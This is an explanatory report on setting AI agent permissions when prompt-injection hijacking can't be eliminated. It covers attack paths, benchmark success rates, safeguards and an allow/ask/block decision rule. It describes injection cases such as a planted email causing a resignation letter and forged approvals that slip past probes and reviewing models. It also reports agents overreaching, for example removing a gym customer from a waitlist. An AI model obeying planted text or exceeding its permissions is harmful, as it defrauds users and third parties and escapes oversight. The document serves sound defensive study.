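# Deciding which agent actions to permit when some rate of hijacking is unavoidable

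## What is being decided when an agent asks to act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes several steps towards a goal set by a user. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, produces text by predicting what comes next. A tool is any software the model can run, such as an email client, a web browser or a bank's payment system. A person can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent with a payment tool can move the money itself. Developers therefore set permissions for what the agent may do alone, what needs a person's consent and what it may not do at all.

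Agents read web pages, shared documents and incoming mail. Strangers can write to all of these, and some of what they write can make an agent act against its user. If agents read only what their users wrote, permissions would be mostly a matter of convenience.

### The invoice assistant

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, send replies, and pay invoices from the user's account. The user tells it to go through the new mail and settle whatever is due. One message is an invoice from an attacker, who has added a few lines meant for software rather than people, claiming that the user has already approved the bill and that the assistant should pay it now.

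The payment then takes the following path.

1. The program that runs the agent gives the model its maker's instructions, the user's request and a list of the tools.
2. The model produces a *tool call*, a short structured text that names a tool and the details the tool needs. This one requests the new mail.
3. The program fetches the mail and adds it to the model's input, the attacker's invoice included.
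4. The model produces another tool call: pay this amount to this account. No money has moved yet, because the call is only a proposal.
5. The program checks the proposal against the permissions. This point between proposal and execution is the *permission gate*.
6. If the proposal passes, the payment system carries it out.

An *action* is a tool call with an effect, such as sending an email, running a command or making a payment. An *indirect prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads, written to make the agent serve someone other than its user. A prompt is the input a model receives, and the injection is indirect because the attacker writes something the agent will later read instead of interacting with the agent. An agent is *hijacked* when it pursues an attacker's aim, usually after a prompt injection. Some sources use "direct" and "indirect" differently. *Shut down prompt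 injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, from the email-security vendor Sublime Security, calls an attack "direct" if it aims at an unrequested action, and keeps "indirect" for text that fools a filter into passing a bad email.

The problem starts at step 3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have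 no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as one text to continue, not through separate channels.

OpenAI demonstrated a hijacking of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An automated attacker, which the company had built to find such weaknesses, placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions planted in it, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

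Criminals have tried something close to the invoice example. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026, which sent invoices of around $88,000, typically to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The messages looked like ordinary fraud to human readers but also carried hidden instructions for any agent that processed them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both people and their AI assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to send cryptocurrency payments.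 These reports establish that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed.

An attacker can also defraud an agent with an invoice that contains no planted instructions. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and pressed accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 each, using a forged invoice and a forged email thread. An assistant told to settle whatever is due might pay such an invoice because it looks like a bill. The payment would still benefit the attacker, so a check on payments also has to cover this case, which a filter that looks only for planted instructions will miss.

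### Allow, block or ask

At the gate, the program can allow the payment, block it, or ask a person to decide. Claude Code, an agent for programmers made by the AI company Anthropic, has a type of rule for each. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule prompts for confirmation every time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so a command on both the deny and allow lists is blocked.

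A rule set in advance for a whole class of actions is a *standing rule*. It spares the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but it can remain in force after it stops making sense. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Claude Cowork, they found that a user who had let the agent read or delete the files in a folder could not withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and kept it.

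Blocking an action leaves the attacker's text in the model's input, so the agent may next propose emailing a bank statement to the attacker. In Claude Code, if a user refuses an action and adds a comment, the model continues working with the comment as the reason for the refusal, whereas refusing without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. After a suspected hijacking, refusing without a comment seems safer.

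A person asked to approve an action may have little more information than the program has. The confirmation prompt for the invoice would show a payee, an amount and perhaps an account number, all of which could look normal if the attacker has imitated a real supplier. Some products replace the person, for some or all actions, with an *automated reviewer*, a second model that judges each proposal. Users do not always know whether a person or a model will review an action. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", yet Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft under "Needs approval" without asking anyone. They concluded that a model sometimes gave the approval, and they found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool.

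Much can also be done before any proposal reaches the gate to reduce the *blast radius*, which is everything a hijacked agent could damage or disclose with the access it holds. The simplest way is to narrow that access. The assistant might be allowed to pay only suppliers the user has paid before, or to draft payments but never send them. OpenAI advises people who use its browser agent to stay logged out of sites the task doesn't require, and to avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to review their mail and take whatever action is needed. The request in the invoice example is similarly broad.

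A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. This works well for software, since the agent can break a copy of the code without harming the original, but poorly for payments, since a payment made inside a sandbox never reaches the recipient. A delay is more useful for payments. The program accepts the order and holds it until the evening so that the user can cancel it, which helps only if someone checks the order before then.

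David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A random correspondent should not be able to operate the user's payment system, so an agent that reads mail from random correspondents should not operate it either. The logic is hard to fault, but the rule would take away the invoice assistant's payment tool as soon as it opens the invoices, and that tool was the reason for having the assistant.

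### Hijacking and overreach

Agents can also *overreach*, which means taking an action beyond what the user asked for with no attacker involved. In a clear case that the Australian press reported in August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency (ASD, 2026). The invoice assistant would overreach if it paid a bill that the user was disputing, or wrote to every supplier to ask for better terms.

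The same gate handles both hijacking and the agent's own errors, which is convenient because a proposed action often doesn't show which one caused it. A payment of $4,000 to an unfamiliar account looks the same whether an attacker prompted it or the model misread a date. Research also tends to treat the two together. Among the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, the most common threat model was a well-meaning but fallible agent that might go wrong through prompt injection, its own errors, or both. Six of the systems had no stated threat model.

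The difference between overreach and hijacking still matters when reading the evidence. Many studies of whether people or models catch bad actions measure overreach, or dangerous commands in general. Unlike an overreaching agent, an attacker has a reason to make the action look harmless, and can also choose the target and the moment, and try again after a failure. A reviewer who stops nine in ten careless deletions may stop a much smaller share of payments that an attacker has disguised as legitimate, so a catch rate measured on overreach is probably too high for hijacking.

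### Who sets the permissions

At least three parties help decide what an assistant at work may do. The product's maker decides which tools exist, what the defaults are and which choices to offer. The organisation's administrator can then narrow them. Anthropic lets an administrator deploy settings to every developer's machine. These override the developer's own settings, except in a few security-sensitive cases where a stricter choice at a lower level still applies. In one of Anthropic's examples, an administrator enforces a list of forbidden actions and prevents users from bypassing permissions altogether. The user chooses from the remaining options.

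Products differ in how much control they give users over an agent's permissions. In the agent mode of ChatGPT, where the model operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way for a user to define permissions. The agent opened Gmail without approval, although the ordinary chat mode required it. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could trigger Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by faking a user's click. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the firm rated the flaw high in severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". The flaw did not involve planted text, but it shows that a user's permission settings can make the same vulnerability more severe.

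Rules that a maker applies to everyone fit some people badly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that blocks passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule would stop a customer of a specialist travel agency from sending the agency their details, and it would still let airlines receive the details of someone who never wants them sent anywhere.

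The interruptions and losses an agent causes often fall on different people. A maker loses customers if its agent interrupts too often and loses reputation if its agent empties someone's account, but the missing money is usually someone else's. An administrator answers for the organisation's losses but doesn't see most of the prompts. An employee has to deal with the prompts while the employer bears the loss, so the employee is tempted to click "allow". Only a private person using their own account bears both the interruptions and the loss. Administrators can also be tempted to allow too much. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's ASD and five counterpart agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks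 the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list belongs to none of these groups, and nobody setting the permissions had to weigh that loss.

### Accepting some chance of an attack

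The organisations closest to the problem do not expect better models to end hijacking, so the difficulties described so far are unlikely to be temporary. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to the scams that people fall for. David C calls it a residual risk that no product can remove. In the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models tested. How often attacks succeed and how far that rate can fall have to be measured, but any rate above zero changes the decision about permissions, because letting the assistant pay invoices then means accepting some chance that a given payment is the attacker's.

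David C advises judging the chance of hijacking by its worst outcome, as if the attacker held the agent's tools directly, and considering not using a language model at all if the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains. The six agencies go further, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice assistant would hardly qualify. But someone still has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and a $30 payment to the usual window cleaner, which the bank can recall until midnight, is much less risky than $88,000 to a new account. A company that employs a human bookkeeper already accepts some chance of paying a forged invoice, and limits it with spending caps and second signatures. It could bring the assistant's share of that chance to zero by taking away the payment tool, but then a person would have to make the assistant's payments by hand.

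## How often are agents hijacked, and can the rate reach zero?

Developers and security firms measure hijacking by attacking agents in test environments. They plant an injection in an email, a web page or a file, give the agent an ordinary task, and count how often it does what the attacker wanted. The share of test attacks that succeed is the *attack success rate*. This rate should always be reported with the number of attempts, because an agent hijacked by 1% of single attempts is much weaker than one hijacked in 1% of cases by an attacker who tries fifteen times.

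### Rates by surface

The rate also depends on the *surface*, the kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic reports figures for several surfaces in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report it published with the model in September 2026. In the table below, "computer use" means operating a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. The safeguards for coding and computer use are *probes*, which check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. The browser safeguard is *auto mode*, which adds a second model that can block the agent's actions. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

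| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 without safeguards | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 | 2.09%, 7 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 | 0.18%, 1 of 14 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
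| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios but different versions of the attacker, an automated tool called Shade from the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it raised the rate for Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because Shade practises on the test scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt. That seems right for a criminal who mails thousands of strangers, but it is less convincing for someone attacking a popular coding agent, who can install the same product and practise on it in private.

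Most of the coding figures for Fable 5.1 reflect the behavior of an older model. When a filter detects dangerous cybersecurity or biology content, Anthropic's products pass the request to an earlier model. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 went to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Opus 5 shows a similar effect. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0.56% against the earlier attacker without such fallbacks, compared with 2.68% in September with them. A user who picks a more robust model may therefore get the robustness of the older model that handles its filtered requests.

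Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and it has built a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The latest version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards specific to prompt injection, Fable 5.1 was hijacked by 0.1% of single attempts and by 1.0% of attackers who had fifteen attempts. With fifteen attempts, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the category closest to an email assistant. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at fifteen attempts, 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

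These rates go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate within fifteen attempts was 2.0% in July, on a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and 4.8% on the September version. The September runs allowed fallbacks, but fallbacks made little difference for the other models Anthropic checked, so the newer attacks probably account for most of the rise.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests newer models on long office tasks, using attack methods that the security vendor's researchers had found in real products. At five attempts, the attack success rate was 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, with margins of two to four percentage points either way. Across the 21 models first tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. PromptArmor promotes the benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models,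 so it had an incentive to find attacks that work. Still, the 10.0% for Opus 5 at five attempts is well above its 3.6% at ten attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The two benchmarks also rank models differently.

OpenAI has published less data that allows a comparison. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Sol, a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation, with few failures when the attack came through the chat and more when it came through tools and outside content. An agent that reads strangers'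 mail faces indirect injection, but the 97.13% score can't be compared with the other figures because the number of attempts isn't given.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

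For Opus 5 on the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, *p* was 0.4%. The formula predicts 3.9% for ten attempts and 5.8% for fifteen, reasonably close to the measured rates of 3.6% and 4.8%.

The formula fits poorly for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on that model in computer use, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula gives a success rate above 99% after 25 independent attempts, yet the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because scenarios differ. If attacks always fail in half of the scenarios and succeed 35.6% of the time in the other half, the average for one attempt is 17.8%, but the total can never exceed 50%. The formula therefore overestimates the risk when scenarios differ, though it underestimates the risk when an attacker learns from each failure, because *p*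 then rises from one attempt to the next.

### The Trajectory Labs test

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a comparison between Anthropic's coding agent and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to do the testing. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

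None of the 720 hijacking attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, where a model also reviews actions, 5.83% succeeded. When Trajectory Labs repeated the test without the reviews, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 19.03%, while the Claude models averaged 0.09%.

If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attacks, 0.09% is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had only about two successful attacks to prevent, so the zero is mainly evidence about the models and hardly any about auto mode. Auto-review had far more successful attacks to prevent, and cut them by about two thirds. Anthropic's browser tests in July are better evidence for auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios, and against Opus 5 in 11. With auto mode, they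 succeeded in none against either model.

The comparison between the two companies has other limits. The attackers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Codex or auto mode, and an attacker who studies a particular permission system may do better. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

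Even for attacks like the ones in the test, zero successes do not mean a rate of zero. The chance of seeing no success in 720 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^720. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%.

The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.4%. If the rate were higher, at least one attack would have succeeded in more than 95% of such tests. A shortcut known as the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives nearly the same answer.

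But the 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. An attack that fails once will probably fail again against the same model in the same task. In the extreme case, the nine repeats of each scenario add no information, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1%, ten times higher. The right figure lies between the two bounds, and finding it would require the results of individual runs. For the 129 browser scenarios, the same cautious calculation gives a bound of about 2.3%.

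Neither bound covers types of attack that the test left out. OpenAI added a similar warning about its alignment tests to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### From a test to a year of use

A test rate measures how often an agent is hijacked when it meets an attack. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, the designers chose environments in which the model always encountered the injection. The chance of at least one hijacking in a year also depends on *m*, the number of attacks the agent meets that year. If we again assume independence, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

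Suppose, using invented numbers, that the invoice assistant reads 10,000 emails a year and one in a thousand carries an injection. Then *m* is 10. The table gives the yearly chance for this value and two others.

| Success rate per attack | 1 attack a year | 10 attacks a year | 100 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.4% (upper bound if all 720 runs count) | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% |
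| 4% (upper bound if only 72 scenarios count) | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review) | 5.8% | 45% | almost 100% |

At ten attacks a year, the chance of a hijacking is 4% if we count runs and 34% if we count scenarios. An error in *m* matters just as much, and *m* is much harder to find. The campaigns that Sublime Security, Barracuda and Zscaler described in 2026 show that injections are in circulation. But to turn a count of campaigns or malicious websites into a rate, someone must also count the ordinary emails and pages that the same agents read. The makers of agents are in the best position to do this. Anthropic already runs probes across many of its products, so it could publish how often they flag something and how many of the flags are false alarms. Until someone releases such a figure, any estimate of the yearly chance of hijacking will combine a measured success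 rate with a guess at *m*.

Benchmark rates also shouldn't simply be multiplied by a count of all attacks in the wild, because Gray Swan keeps attacks that have worked on several models, and many real ones are probably cruder. However, an attacker who has an effective attack has no reason to use a weaker one.

The average can also mislead an employer with a thousand assistants. Anthropic points out that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. At a success rate of 0.1%, such a mailing would hijack one assistant on average. But the assistants run the same model and read the same text, so their failures will tend to coincide. Most mailings would hijack none, and an occasional one would hijack a great many.

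### The argument that zero is out of reach

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, and Britain's cyber-security agency holds that some risk will always remain. Both views are engineering judgements. The agency bases its view on the way current models mix instructions with data, which a different design might in principle avoid. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can succeed with a false statement of fact.

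One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email need not contain any instruction to the agent, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. The agent will refuse approved refunds if it ignores every such claim, and pay unapproved ones if it believes them all.

The formal version involves two situations. In the first, the approval is real and the refund is appropriate. In the second, an attacker has made up the approval, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts it. The agent has the same information in both, so under any policy it issues the refund with the same probability, *r*. The attack therefore succeeds with probability *r*, and the agent wrongly refuses the real request with probability 1 − *r*. These error rates add to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount. The agent can reduce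 the attack's success rate to zero only by refusing every legitimate request that it can't distinguish from the attack.

So the argument rules out only a hijacking rate of zero without any loss of usefulness, and only where such pairs of situations exist. An assistant that can pay only the accounts on a list it cannot edit will never pay a stranger's account, whatever it reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that an indistinguishable pair always exists, because that depends on what the agent can check. An agent can tell the two situations apart in some pairs by checking a cryptographic signature, looking at the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the remaining ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent new contexts without limit and each check covers only some of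 them. That is plausible, but it is a forecast. The argument also doesn't indicate how often an agent will meet the fraudulent situation in such a pair.

The main experiment used an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. An attacking model wrote emails designed to make the assistant send a reply anyway. It had access to the assistant's standing instructions, received feedback after each failure, and had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. At a 0.67% success rate, 45 independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 26% of the time, so the rest of the increase came from better attacks. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked on other models without further changes, at rates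 from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The 96.7% figure covers a narrow case. Success meant that the assistant sent an email without permission, which may be harmless. It did not require moving money or leaking a document. The assistant was a model with a prompt and an email tool, without a commercial product's layers of protection. The models are also older than those in Anthropic's and PromptArmor's latest tests. Attackers rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 when they argued that replying would serve the user but did not invent an approval.

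Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's injection filters on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The filters ranked an email with such a claim above one without it 43% to 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test was hard because the filters saw only the email and couldn't know what the user had authorised. A filter in a real product will often have the same difficulty if it inspects only incoming text.

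### The case that the rate is becoming negligible

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote in July that Opus 5 "is very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's tests that month gave him good grounds. Before any safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 between an eighth and a thirteenth as often as against Opus 4.8 in browsing, coding and computer use. Fable 5.1 then improved on Opus 5 on the harder version of Gray Swan's benchmark. If progress like this continues, hijackings could become rarer than the agent's ordinary mistakes, and the impossibility argument would still be true but would matter little in practice.

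Safeguards could lower the rate further. Anthropic's probes check what comes in and its reviewing model checks what goes out, and the company says an attack has to defeat both independently. If each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get through. But a forged approval might get past both, because it can look like ordinary correspondence to the probes and like the user's consent to the payment when the reviewing model checks it. The misses would then be related, and the combined miss rate would be closer to one in ten.

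The evidence for the optimistic view comes mostly from attacks that were already known, often found by practising on an older model. It is good evidence about attackers who reuse known methods, but weaker evidence about new methods, which keep appearing. Constantin reported in July that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days. When Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker, it succeeded at least once in each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, even with the probes on.

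A rising number of attacks can also offset a falling success rate. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so fraud against people can be profitable even if hardly anyone falls for it. The same will be true of fraud against agents once enough of them can make payments. If *p* falls to a tenth of its present value while *m* grows tenfold, the invoice assistant's yearly chance of being hijacked stays about the same.

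## When should an action be allowed, blocked or put to a person?

Every payment that the invoice assistant proposes carries some chance of being the attacker's. Whoever sets the permissions can compare the three possible responses by their *expected value*, which is the average result over many similar proposals. The calculation uses six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the proposed action serves an attacker.
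- *B* is the benefit if the action is legitimate, such as the time the user saves by not paying the bill by hand.
- *L* is the loss if the action serves an attacker.
- *c* is the cost of one review, which is mostly the reviewer's time.
- *d*, the catch rate, is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops.
- *f*, the false block rate, is the share of legitimate actions that the reviewer stops.

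### Deriving the rule

Blocking an action has a value of zero because it leaves the user where they were before the agent proposed it. If the agent proposed paying a bill, for example, the user can still pay it by hand. Allowing the action or putting it to a person is a gain or loss relative to that position.

If the program allows the action, the user gains *B* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*:

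allow = (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*.

If a person reviews the action first, a legitimate action passes with probability 1 − *f* and a bad one with probability 1 − *d*. The review costs *c* in either case:

ask = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

The best response is the one with the highest value. Allowing beats blocking when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*, which rearranges to

*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

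Asking beats allowing when

*qdL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fB*.

The left side is the average loss that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the benefit lost when the reviewer stops legitimate actions. Finally, asking beats blocking when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*,

so the legitimate actions that pass must be worth more than the reviews and the missed attacks together.

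Counting blocking as zero is a simplification. Gu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* that an agent may try again after a refusal, and that each new attempt costs another model run. These costs are tiny next to *L* but can matter when *B* is only a few dollars.

### The invoice payment in numbers

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 proposed payments serves an attacker and that a legitimate payment saves the user $5 of work. If a bad payment loses $20,000, allowing every payment is worth 0.9999 × $5 − 0.0001 × $20,000, or about $3.00 per payment. Suppose also that a review takes a minute and costs $0.50, and that the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of legitimate payments. The table compares allowing every payment with asking a reviewer who catches 90% of bad payments, and with asking one who catches 13.6%, a figure from research on how people handle approval prompts.

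| Loss from a bad payment | Catch rate | Allow | Ask | Block | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | $3.00 | $4.20 | $0 | Ask |
| $20,000 | 13.6% | $3.00 | $2.67 | $0 | Allow |
| $200,000 | 90% | −$15.00 | $2.40 | $0 | Ask |
| $200,000 | 13.6% | −$15.00 | −$12.88 | $0 | Block |

With the good reviewer, asking is the best response at either loss. With the weak reviewer, allowing the action is best at the smaller loss and blocking it is best at the larger one. If the other numbers stay the same, asking the good reviewer is best for any loss between about $6,700 and $440,000, while asking the weak reviewer is best only between about $44,000 and $51,000.

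A reviewer can also be too weak to be worth asking at any level of risk. Asking has its best chance when allowing and blocking are equally good, at *q* = *B*/(*B* + *L*). Putting this value into the formula for asking shows that it can beat both alternatives only if

*d* > *f* + *c*/*B* + *c*/*L*.

In the example, the right side is about 12%, and the weak reviewer catches barely more than that. If each review took four minutes and cost $2, the reviewer would need to catch more than 42%. When a reviewer catches less than the minimum, the reviews aren't worth their cost, and it is better to allow or block the action without one.

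### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this three-way choice in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz first considered four outcomes, in which the program acted or didn't and the user wanted the service or didn't, and gave each a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. The expected utility of each choice, plotted against the probability, is a straight line, and the lines for acting and doing nothing cross at a threshold. Adding a line for asking typically gives two thresholds, with doing nothing best at low probabilities, asking best in the middle and acting best at high ones.

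The invoice rule has the same form, with 1 − *q* as the probability that the user would want the payment. But opening a calendar by mistake wastes only a few seconds, and LookOut's user knew whether they wanted an appointment. A user asked to approve a payment may not know whose account it will reach, so the invoice rule also needs *d* and *f*. The rule treats each action separately. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, whereas an early error in a long task can ruin later steps.

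Medicine has a similar rule that accounts for unreliable checks. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test, and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) leaves out the reviewer's errors. It says a model should hand a decision to a person when the model's chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. For the $20,000 payment, the model would ask whenever *q* exceeds *c*/*L*, or 1 in 40,000. With the weak reviewer, that threshold should be almost nine times higher. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does include a fallible senior reviewer, and under its rule the agent escalates less readily as that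 reviewer becomes less reliable.

Choosing between allowing and blocking an action is a case of *cost-sensitive classification*, which picks the label with the lowest expected cost even if another label is more likely. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card transaction although it is probably legitimate. Approving a legitimate transaction earns the bank 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. The bank should then refuse a $10,000 transaction if the chance of fraud exceeds about 2.1%.

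Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The cost table supplied with a well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases. The invoice calculation would make the same kind of error if it counted the $5 benefit twice, as a gain from allowing the action and as a cost of blocking it.

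*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether weighing the chance of an error by its consequences helps. When a gate gave the most scrutiny to the actions most likely to fail, 14.75% of tasks had a seriously harmful failure. Ranking actions by the chance of failure multiplied by its severity reduced this to 5.82% with the same amount of computation. CASEL's own rule, which also counts the resources each check uses, had a rate of 7.02% but sent about 30% fewer actions to a person. These results assume that human approval lets through only 4% of failures, compared with 42% for automatic verification. A person who missed 86% would do worse than the automatic check, so the simulation provides little evidence about inattentive reviewers.

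### Rare attacks and false alarms

A reviewer who stops 90% of bad payments and only 2% of legitimate ones sounds accurate. But out of a million payments, 100 would be bad and the reviewer would stop 90 of them, along with 19,998 legitimate ones. Only 0.45% of the stopped payments would be attacks. In general, the share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is

*qd*/(*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

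Overlooking the effect of *q* is called the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates this effect for a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Based on studies of industrial plants, Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

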